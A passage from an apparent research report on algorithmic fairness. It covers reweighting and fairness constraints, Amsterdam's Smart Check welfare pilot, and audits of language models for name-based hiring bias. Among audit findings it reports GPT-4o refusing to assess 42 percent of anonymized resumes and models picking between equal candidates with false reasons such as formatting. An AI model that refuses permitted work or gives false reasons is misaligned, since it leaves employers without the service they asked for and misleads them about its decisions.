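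The theorems also do not establish how large a disparity has to be. With the base rates recorded in Broward County, equally reliable flags required some inequality in error rates, but not a 22-point gap in false positive rates. That gap was 11 points when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags. A company that cites the theorems to defend its product still has to show that it could not have made the gap smaller without unacceptable drawbacks.

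A court cannot avoid the problem by giving up software, either. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their proof applies to any way of assigning risks to people, including human judgment. A judge whose private estimates of risk were perfectly calibrated for two groups with different base rates would also give harmless people in one group higher estimates on average, but there would be no record of the estimates to check.

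## Whether correcting biased data works, and what it costs in accuracy

Designers who suspect that their records are biased can correct the records before training, or train on them as they are and require the finished model to meet a fairness standard. Either step nearly always makes the model less accurate when accuracy is measured against the records, because ordinary training already fits the records as closely as it can. But it can make the model more accurate when accuracy is measured against what is true.

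### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more during training. The usual method gives each combination of group and label the weight

cases expected if label and group were unrelated ÷ cases actually recorded.

The company with the prejudiced managers had 1,000 employees in each of two equally able groups, and gave good ratings to 450 in the first and 300 in the second. That makes 750 good ratings among 2,000 people, so one would expect 375 in each group:

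| | Recorded cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, good rating | 450 | 0.83 | 375 |
| First group, no good rating | 550 | 1.14 | 625 |
| Second group, good rating | 300 | 1.25 | 375 |
| Second group, no good rating | 700 | 0.89 | 625 |

*AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit for detecting and reducing bias, applies the method to income records. Women in the data were 19.7 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income, and weighting the records brought the gap close to zero.

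The company would gain less than the table suggests. For competent people, reweighting changes the predicted chance of a good rating from 90 to 87 percent in the first group and from 60 to 68 percent in the second. The company promotes people above 70 percent, so it would still promote nobody from the second group. The managers made mistakes only about competent people, but reweighting gives the same weight to all 700 people without a good rating, including 500 who did not deserve one.

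*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) concludes from simulations that reweighting may work when both groups ought to be selected at the same rate and there is evidence that the system selects one too often and the other too rarely. It is a poor way to help one group without taking anything from the other. It does the most harm to small groups with a high base rate. Developers need to check each group's error rates before and after reweighting, because neither overall accuracy nor a comparison of selection rates reveals this harm.

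### Recovering the true labels

Jiang and Nachum choose the weights by their results instead. Their method assumes that the true labels meet a chosen standard of fairness. If that standard is an equal share of positive labels in every group, their assumptions imply that the bias multiplies everyone's odds of a positive label by a factor that depends only on their group, so

true odds = recorded odds × e^λ,

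where λ is a number for each group. Nobody knows λ in advance, so the algorithm finds it by trial. It trains a model and compares the groups' average predictions. If one group's average is too low, it gives more weight to that group's positive cases and less to its negative ones, then trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that the mix of people in the data changes slightly.

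In the company, a competent person's recorded odds of a good rating are 90 to 10, or 9, in the first group and 60 to 40, or 1.5, in the second. If the company adjusts only the second group's weights, the algorithm will settle on a factor of 6, so good ratings in that group count six times as much as the other records. Competent people in both groups then get a prediction of 90 percent, and the company promotes all 1,000 of them. The correction works because the two groups really are equally able.

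Jiang and Nachum tested the method on five standard datasets. With equal selection rates as the goal, the results were:

| Data | Error before | Error after | Gap in selection rates before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 9.6% | 3.5 points | 0.6 points |
| German credit | 24.9% | 25.2% | 7.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Adult incomes | 14.2% | 16.5% | 11.7 points | 0.4 points |
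| COMPAS | 31.5% | 35.4% | 20.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Crime in communities | 11.6% | 30.1% | 42.1 points | 1.1 points |

Correcting biased data can have almost no effect on the error rate or can nearly triple it, and the increase is largest where the original gap was largest. But errors here are disagreements with the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the new "errors" are correct predictions.

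Another test, by Jiang and Nachum, avoids this problem. They changed the labels of a random 20 percent of the training images in a set of handwritten digits to "2", then scored the resulting models against correct labels. Ordinary training got 88.2 percent of the digits right, their method got 96.2 percent, and training on correct labels got 97.9 percent. However, they had given their method the correct share of 2s, one tenth, and a company rarely knows the equivalent fact about its staff.

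### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that requiring equal opportunity can sometimes bring the same benefit as correcting the data.

Suppose 3,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs. Half of each group have strong applications. Of the strong applicants, 80 percent would do the job well, compared with 20 percent of the weak ones, so the most accurate rule is to hire everyone with a strong application. But a prejudiced panel has recorded half of group B's suitable applicants, chosen at random, as unsuitable:

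| | Applicants | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Group A, weak | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| Group B, strong | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Group B, weak | 500 | 100 | 50 |

According to the records, most of the strong applicants in group B are unsuitable. A model trained only for accuracy will therefore select the strong applicants from group A and nobody from group B.

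| Rule | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Hire strong applicants from A only | 850 | 1,100 |
| Hire strong applicants from both groups | 950 | 800 |
| Hire nobody | 1,750 | 2,000 |

Suppose the designer requires the model to hire the same share of recorded-suitable people from each group. The first rule fails because it hires 80 percent of them in group A and none in group B. The second rule passes because it hires 80 percent in both, 1,200 out of 1,500 in group A and 200 out of 250 in group B. The shares match because the panel's mistakes were random and so removed the same proportion of strong and weak candidates from the suitable pile. Hiring nobody also passes, but it produces a much larger error because it rejects all the good applicants in group A too. Training therefore produces the second rule. An engineer checking against the records would see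 the error rate rise from 21 to 24 percent, even though the true error rate fell from 28 to 20 percent.

Blum and Stangl's general model uses five numbers. Group B makes up a share r of the population. The best possible rule is wrong about a share η of each group, because the features are imperfect. Group B's truly positive cases get into the data with probability β₊ and its negative cases with probability β₋. The panel then mislabels a share ν of the positive cases as negative. The theorem says that equal opportunity recovers the most accurate rule if

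(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first inequality ensures that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than selecting nobody, and the second ensures that it has fewer than selecting everybody. In the hiring example, where r is 0.25, η is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and no cases are missing, the left sides are 0.40 and 0.65. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both inequalities hold no matter how many positive cases are mislabelled or missing, as long as a few remain.

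### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that the best rule selects the same share of both groups and is equally accurate for each, so the true base rates must be equal. If only 40 percent of group B had strong applications, the best rule would hire 73 percent of its truly suitable applicants, compared with 80 percent in group A. That rule would violate equal opportunity even on perfect records, so a model trained under that constraint could never match it. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates are sometimes unrealistic, but they point to crimes that two groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest one group far more often.

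The bias must also be random among people with the same true label. If the panel had mislabelled half the strong suitable applicants in group B but none of the weak ones, the best rule would hire 200 of the 300 people recorded as suitable, or 67 percent, and would fail the test. A prejudiced manager may well make more mistakes about some kinds of candidate than others.

The result also fails when group B is large and the bias is severe. If each group had 1,000 applicants and the panel mislabelled 90 percent of the suitable people in group B, the best rule would disagree with the records in 670 cases, while hiring nobody would disagree in only 550. Training would therefore produce a rule that rejects everyone in both groups, which satisfies equal opportunity but helps no one.

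*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) gives a different proof of the theorem, for populations in which nobody's chance of the outcome is close to one half. Real applicants are often borderline, so this condition may not hold in practice.

Choosing a slightly different standard can undo the benefit. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. In the hiring example, the best rule violates this requirement because it appears to hire 40 percent of group B's unsuitable applicants and 20 percent of group A's. The extra "unsuitable" people are good candidates whom the panel mislabelled. Demographic parity fails when cases are missing. Suppose half of each group is suitable, the features identify them perfectly, and half of group B's suitable people never enter the files. The best rule then violates parity by selecting a third of the remaining group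 B and half of group A. Parity can work under mislabelling, however. In the hiring example, the best rule selects half of each group, so requiring parity would lead to it, just as requiring equal opportunity does. Blum and Stangl's claim that parity also fails under mislabelling is therefore too strong.

Blum and Stangl also studied a form of reweighting that gives extra weight to group B's positive cases until their share matches group A's. This works in the hiring example with a weight of 3, but it can fail when two biases offset each other. Suppose group B has 800 people, of whom 200 are suitable, and group A has the same proportion of suitable people. Two-thirds of group B's unsuitable people are missing from the data, and the panel labels half of the suitable ones unsuitable. The data then contain 400 people from group B, of whom 100 are labelled suitable. This is the same share as in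 group A, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of group B's suitable candidates have the wrong label.

### Measured costs in courts and public services

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the drawbacks of applying several fairness standards in Broward County. Using ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants, they trained their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. If the court detained 30 percent of defendants, using one risk threshold for everyone, it would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those not arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

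The researchers looked for the thresholds that would remove each kind of disparity while preventing as much violent crime as possible:

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

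The increase happens because the court has to release some higher-risk defendants from one group and detain lower-risk defendants from the other in their place.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a very different result. They studied programs that have more people in need than places:

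- mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school fundraising projects at risk of going unfunded, a program the researchers invented to have a public dataset

In each of the four settings, the researchers kept the number of places fixed and adjusted the thresholds until the program reached the same share of people in need in every group. They chose the thresholds on earlier data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to. Before the adjustment, the share of people in need whom the program would reach using the Kansas model was 40 to 100 percent higher for white people than for Black people. Afterwards, the two shares were about equal. The share of places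 that went to people who had the predicted outcome changed by less than 1 percentage point in all four settings, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that little accuracy was lost because places were scarce. The San Salvador program could take about 3 percent of students, so nearly everyone close to the cut-off had a high risk. If a program swaps 20 people with a 45 percent risk for 20 with a 43 percent risk, it loses less than half a correct choice on average. The researchers expect larger losses where a program selects more people, or where the features predict much less well for one group. A court that detains 30 percent of defendants is an example of the first case. The two studies equalized different things, so they don't contradict each other, and neither gives a general figure for the accuracy lost to fairness.

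Both studies measured accuracy against recorded outcomes. Suppose a court in Broward County releases 100 Black defendants with a 30 percent chance of arrest and detains 100 white defendants with a 20 percent chance, rather than the reverse. The records would show 10 more violent crimes. But if police catch 90 percent of Black offenders and 60 percent of white ones, both groups have a true risk of about 33 percent, and the swap adds no violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this problem is smaller for violent crime, because the racial mix of people arrested matches what victims report. Fogliato found that the racial gap in arrests for violence does not always go in the same direction, which gives some reason to doubt this. The 7 and 9 percent figures could therefore be too high or too low.

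### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct biased data in its welfare office, then tested the corrected model on new applicants. Few cities have let outsiders see such a test, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use are still rare. Amsterdam gave journalists its documents and several versions of its model, and ran the journalists' analyses on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

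Amsterdam began work in 2019 on a system for screening welfare applications. The Netherlands was then learning that its national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find a higher proportion of faulty applications. Caseworkers already passed suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong.

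Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers' first screening. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It learned from 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this judgment was partly subjective. The training data also covered only people somebody had already chosen to investigate, a case of selective labels. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50 percent of the training cases had the positive label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with.

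The first model gave these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Blameless applicants who were flagged (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Blameless non-Dutch applicants were far more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch ones, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation according to the labels. Given the impossibility proofs, we should expect this kind of conflict when base rates differ that much.

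The city chose to equalize the last row, the share of people wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That share was nearly twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for people with Western ones. To correct this, the city's engineers reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the opposite for the rest. The two groups' shares were then almost equal.

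But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates wanted the project stopped, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

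The city went ahead with a pilot. It wrote in its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, which flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that should be flagged. The bias had also reversed. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

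The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which about half the cases were positive. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If only 7 percent of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and the training cases were otherwise typical, an application with a score of 0.56 has about a 9 percent chance of deserving it. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have solved this by raising the threshold.

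The reversed bias is harder to explain. The engineers had fitted the weights to the errors in one set of old investigations, and the pilot's applicants were a different and less suspicious group. A correction that balances the errors in one population can easily overshoot in another. Chance may have contributed too, since 1,600 applications produce fairly few wrong flags in each group. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

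### Comparison with human deciders

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city had also tested them and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, the same groups that fared worst in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the Pulitzer Center that stopping it in effect meant choosing to keep a biased process. On these results he is right, but that doesn't mean the city should have kept the model, which led to more investigations without finding faulty applications any more reliably.

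The strongest evidence in favour of algorithms comes from bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past cases and simulated using it in place of judges. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. The gains included reductions in violent crime, and were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

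In their Broward County analysis, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that an algorithm constrained to be fair prevented less crime than the best unconstrained one. But a constrained algorithm might still prevent more crime than the judges it would replace, and treat the races more equally. Subtracting 9 percent from 24.7 percent wouldn't show whether it would, because the studies used different defendants and outcomes.

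The bail simulation also had to account for selective labels, since a judge's mistakes are recorded only when she releases someone. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that this imbalance may push people towards harsher decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed the missing outcomes partly by comparing strict and lenient judges, as in Lakkaraju's earlier work.

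Laboratory comparisons of people and algorithms depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier experiment had found that members of the public predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The algorithms' lead was especially large when people were not told after each guess whether they were right, and judges rarely get feedback that quickly.

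Most algorithms advise people instead of replacing them, and people may use the advice unevenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, sometimes with a risk score. Seeing the score reduced the chance that they would jail an affluent defendant from 59.5 to 44.4 percent, but raised it for a poor defendant from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. A score that is accurate for both groups can still widen the gap between them if judges react this way. A city or court should therefore test the decisions its staff make with the software as well as the software's predictions.

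### Checking a correction against independent outcomes

Whether a correction helps depends mainly on whether the groups' true base rates differ as much as the recorded ones, which can't be learned from the training data. Amsterdam could have found out by drawing a random sample from all its applications, including those that neither caseworkers nor the model had flagged. Investigators would examine each one without knowing the applicant's nationality, the model's score or the caseworker's opinion. The city had already shown that part of this was possible when, before the pilot, staff re-examined applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A random sample would show the true share of faulty applications in each group, and the city could score the original model, the reweighted model and its caseworkers against the investigators' findings.

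The sample would have to be fairly large. With 500 blameless people in each of two groups, the test would probably detect a difference between false positive rates of 10 and 16 percent, but it could easily miss one between 10 and 12 percent. Smaller groups, such as migrant women with children, would need their own samples. The city would also have to repeat the test on new applicants after every correction, because Smart Check had passed when tested on the old data.

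## Whether language models repeat the bias in their training text

Amsterdam's engineers could list the 3,400 investigations that Smart Check learned from, but an employer who asks a general-purpose language model to screen applicants has no such list. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool learned from resumes sent to Amazon, whereas a language model usually hasn't been trained on the employer's files, and nobody trained it to predict whom that employer would hire.

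Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of training text, much of it from the web. The label for each passage is the word that came next, so a stereotype that is common in the text helps the model predict. In post-training, developers train the model further on the behaviour they prefer. They may give it good answers to copy, show it pairs of answers with the better one marked, or reward it for answers that pass a program's check. These labels come from the developer, so post-training can weaken, remove or reverse a preference the model learned from the text.

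### What the text teaches and what later training changes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. It used pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and checked which one each copy assigned a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7 percent of pre-training, while the model was still learning basic language skills. The preference changed little after that, even during post-training.

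They also measured how strongly the training text linked the words in each pair, using

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose "nurse" appears in 1 percent of passages and "she" in 20 percent. If the two words were unrelated, both would appear in 0.2 percent of passages. If 0.6 percent contain both, the ratio in brackets is 3, so the PMI is positive. The more strongly the text favoured the stereotyped wording, the more the models tended to favour it. This is a correlation, and it concerns sentences rather than decisions about people, but it is what we would expect if models learn stereotypes from text.

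Post-training can change a model's answers substantially while leaving its stereotypes in place. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the open model OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their sex. The stories had more female characters after each stage of post-training. After the last stage, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times as high as before post-training. An increase of that size would raise a share of 50 percent to 76 percent, but a share of 1 percent to only about 3 percent. The odds that a secretary would be a woman were still more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter.

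The researchers could not find the cause in the examples used for the first stage of post-training. Female words were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise found that post-training generally raised models' scores for expertise but did not much change how demographic groups ranked.

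### An audit of fourteen models

Collier exposed the program at St George's by changing the sex and race on one application. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending them applications that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to 14 language models, using 6,006 real American job postings.

Each posting had four pairs of candidates, for 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The model was given one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A second set of 48,048 pairs compared men with women. In this table, positive numbers mean an advantage for white-coded or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap that is statistically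 significant after allowing for the number of models tested.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.68* |
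| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model that clearly favoured white-coded names and the only one that clearly favoured men. The later models either favoured Black-coded names and women or showed no clear gap.

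GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 10 percent of candidates with Black-coded names and 8 percent of those with white-coded names. Gao and colleagues say this gap is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment at 108 large American companies. But *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same experiment, which would make the two gaps about equal. Either way, the comparison is rough, because GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of candidates, far more than a real employer would interview.

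Names can affect a model's answers even when the gap between races is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 pairs, or 7 percent. It favoured the white-coded name in 871 of these and the Black-coded name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 6 percent of pairs. Gao and colleagues set the models to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. If that worked, names changed the newer model's answers slightly more often than the older one's, but the newer model did not consistently favour one race.

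Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, so their audit cannot show how models of that year behaved in general. They also switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, although an employer might leave it on. They do not explain why GPT-oss-120b's answer was yes for 13 percent of candidates in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test. They call the results "consistent with the hypothesis" that post-training reversed the bias, but they did not test any model before its post-training.

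### Other audits of hiring

The preference for women also appears in Japanese. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 resumes in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female first names. On a scale of 1 to 10, resumes with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The difference was clear for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, but not statistically significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Because the resumes were American ones that Claude had rewritten, the study is a better test of how models respond to Japanese names and prompts than of how they judge Japanese careers.

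Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and sex made no significant difference. Removing the name necessarily eliminated the gap, because the male and female versions were then identical. But real resumes often contain other clues to a candidate's sex, such as the women's chess club that Amazon's tool marked down. Removing names also led GPT-4o to refuse to assess 42 percent of the anonymous candidates.

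Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite JobFair, a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, which is based on a 2024 thesis, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period. Across all of them, women were 14 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same resume, although most of the models offered women less pay. So the claim that models switched from favouring men to favouring women after 2023 is weak, and the direction of the bias may depend on the prompt and the resumes.

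### Whether the models choose good candidates

A screener that chose candidates at random would show no gap between names, but it would be useless. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models pick the better candidate. It uses "validity" in the psychological sense, that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, rather than the logical sense.

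They collected 186 job descriptions and had Claude and Gemini write a resume that met each job's requirements. They then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so that one resume in each pair was clearly stronger. The models could choose a candidate or decline to choose. When the resumes differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger one in 87 percent of the pairs written by Claude and 93 percent of those written by Gemini. GPT-5 did so in 83 and 90 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44 and 50 percent. Most models' mistakes were refusals to choose. When the resumes differed by three qualifications, the best models chose the stronger one 98 or 99 percent of the time.

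Other pairs were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race and sex, so the right answer was to decline to choose. Most models still chose somebody in more than 10 percent of these pairs, sometimes giving a false reason such as better formatting. When forced to choose, models tended to select white men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. This study used fuller resumes and a different task from Gao and colleagues', and its results support the direction of theirs.

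Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, on 210 resumes for 14 jobs in India. The results depended heavily on how the question was asked. For a software job, removing three required qualifications from the resumes lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but when asked for a simple decision, the model shortlisted every version. A yes-or-no audit like Gao and colleagues' could miss an effect of names in the same way.

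When models compare candidates directly, the order of the resumes can affect their choice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two resumes less than half the time when it came first, and much more often when it came second.

Roy and colleagues found no overall difference in scores between surnames from castes and tribes that India's constitution protects and other surnames, but individual scores could differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 for the same complete resume. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, so the examples don't show how common these differences are.

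None of these audits covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and results for cheaper or older models may not apply to them. In Castleman and colleagues' tests, larger and newer models were generally better at finding the stronger candidate, but not consistently fairer between groups.

### Whether reasoning reduces bias

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested its effect with a word-association task. In one version, the model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and must attach a man's or a woman's name to each, such as "Ben" or "Julia". Its score is

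share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1.

If Ben gets 6 of 7 career words and Julia gets 5 of 7 family words, the score is 0.57. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 is the maximum. These are the averages over 15 stereotypes about race, sex, religion and health:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 | 0.408 |
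| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.001 |

The Claude comparison is the best evidence that reasoning can help, because the researchers switched reasoning on in the same model. The second row compares two different OpenAI models, so something other than reasoning may explain the drop. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step instead.

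Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near bad or good things. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the models, so it does not seem to weaken every association a model has learned from word patterns. One explanation they suggest is that reasoning brings in the values that developers taught the model about social groups.

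Reasoning can also lead a model to a stereotyped answer. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about people from different groups. The accompanying text did not answer some of the questions. In one such case, a small model correctly concluded that the answer was unknown, but then kept reasoning, made assumptions about age and technology, and gave a biased answer. Human annotators examined 300 faulty pieces of reasoning and found that 85 percent repeated a stereotype and 74 percent included irrelevant or invented details.

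A 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of the Qwen model answered 91.7 percent of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 98.7 percent for the ordinary version. The reasoning version did better on questions that the text did answer, with 95.4 percent correct compared with 89.7 percent. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences. When Luo and colleagues turned reasoning off in two smaller reasoning models, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points and bias increased.

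The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested hiring. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked older models to give reasons for their hiring decisions, the models hired fewer people, but their bias did not reliably fall. An employer should therefore audit a model with the reasoning setting it will use for real applicants.

### Separating the text from later training

Castleman and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, suspect that post-training has over-corrected an earlier bias against Black people and women. Bone and colleagues came closest to testing this. They gave ten open models a job advertisement and two applicants, and changed the name and graduation date of one applicant to signal race, sex and age. Each model made 121,600 choices before post-training and another 121,600 after it. This is how many of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference:

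| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Against Black-coded names | 3 | 0 |
| For Black-coded names | 5 | 5 |
| Against women | 0 | 0 |
| For women | 7 | 8 |
| Against older applicants | 5 | 10 |

Gemma 3 and Granite 4 fit part of the over-correction explanation. Before post-training, a Black-coded name reduced an applicant's chance of selection by about 7 points in each model, and post-training removed nearly all of that penalty. But most of the models had no bias against Black-coded names to correct, and none had a bias against women. Post-training also worsened outcomes for older applicants in eight of the ten models, by an average of 3.6 points across all ten.

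A model's bias matters more if many employers use similar models. Post-training made the models give more weight to qualifications, so different models more often rejected the same applicants. The share of applicants who were unlikely to be chosen by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. After post-training, it was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

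However, a model that chooses almost at random will show little bias, and some of the base models came close to doing so. For one of them, Moonlight, all the measured factors together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in its choices. The small gaps before post-training may therefore partly reflect the models' inability to do the task.

Other studies offer ways to improve the test. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the post-training data of two model families and found that the models' biases depended mostly on pre-training. It studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, so the result may not hold for biases about race or sex. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) gave the same prompt to a model before and after post-training, then gave the post-trained version the prompt again in chat format.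 This separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format.

A full experiment would vary both the text and the post-training. Researchers could pre-train one set of models on ordinary text and another on the same text with Black-coded and white-coded names exchanged at random, so that the surrounding text no longer differed by the race a name suggests. They would then give both sets the same post-training and run the same name-swap audit before and after it. They would need to train each version several times, because Yahia and colleagues found that scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points among ten models that differed only in their random starting point.

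Suppose the models trained on ordinary text favour white-coded names by 4 points before post-training, and the others have no gap. The results afterwards could look like either of these:

| | Ordinary text | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training removes what the text taught | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training adds a 6-point preference for Black-coded names | −2 | −6 |

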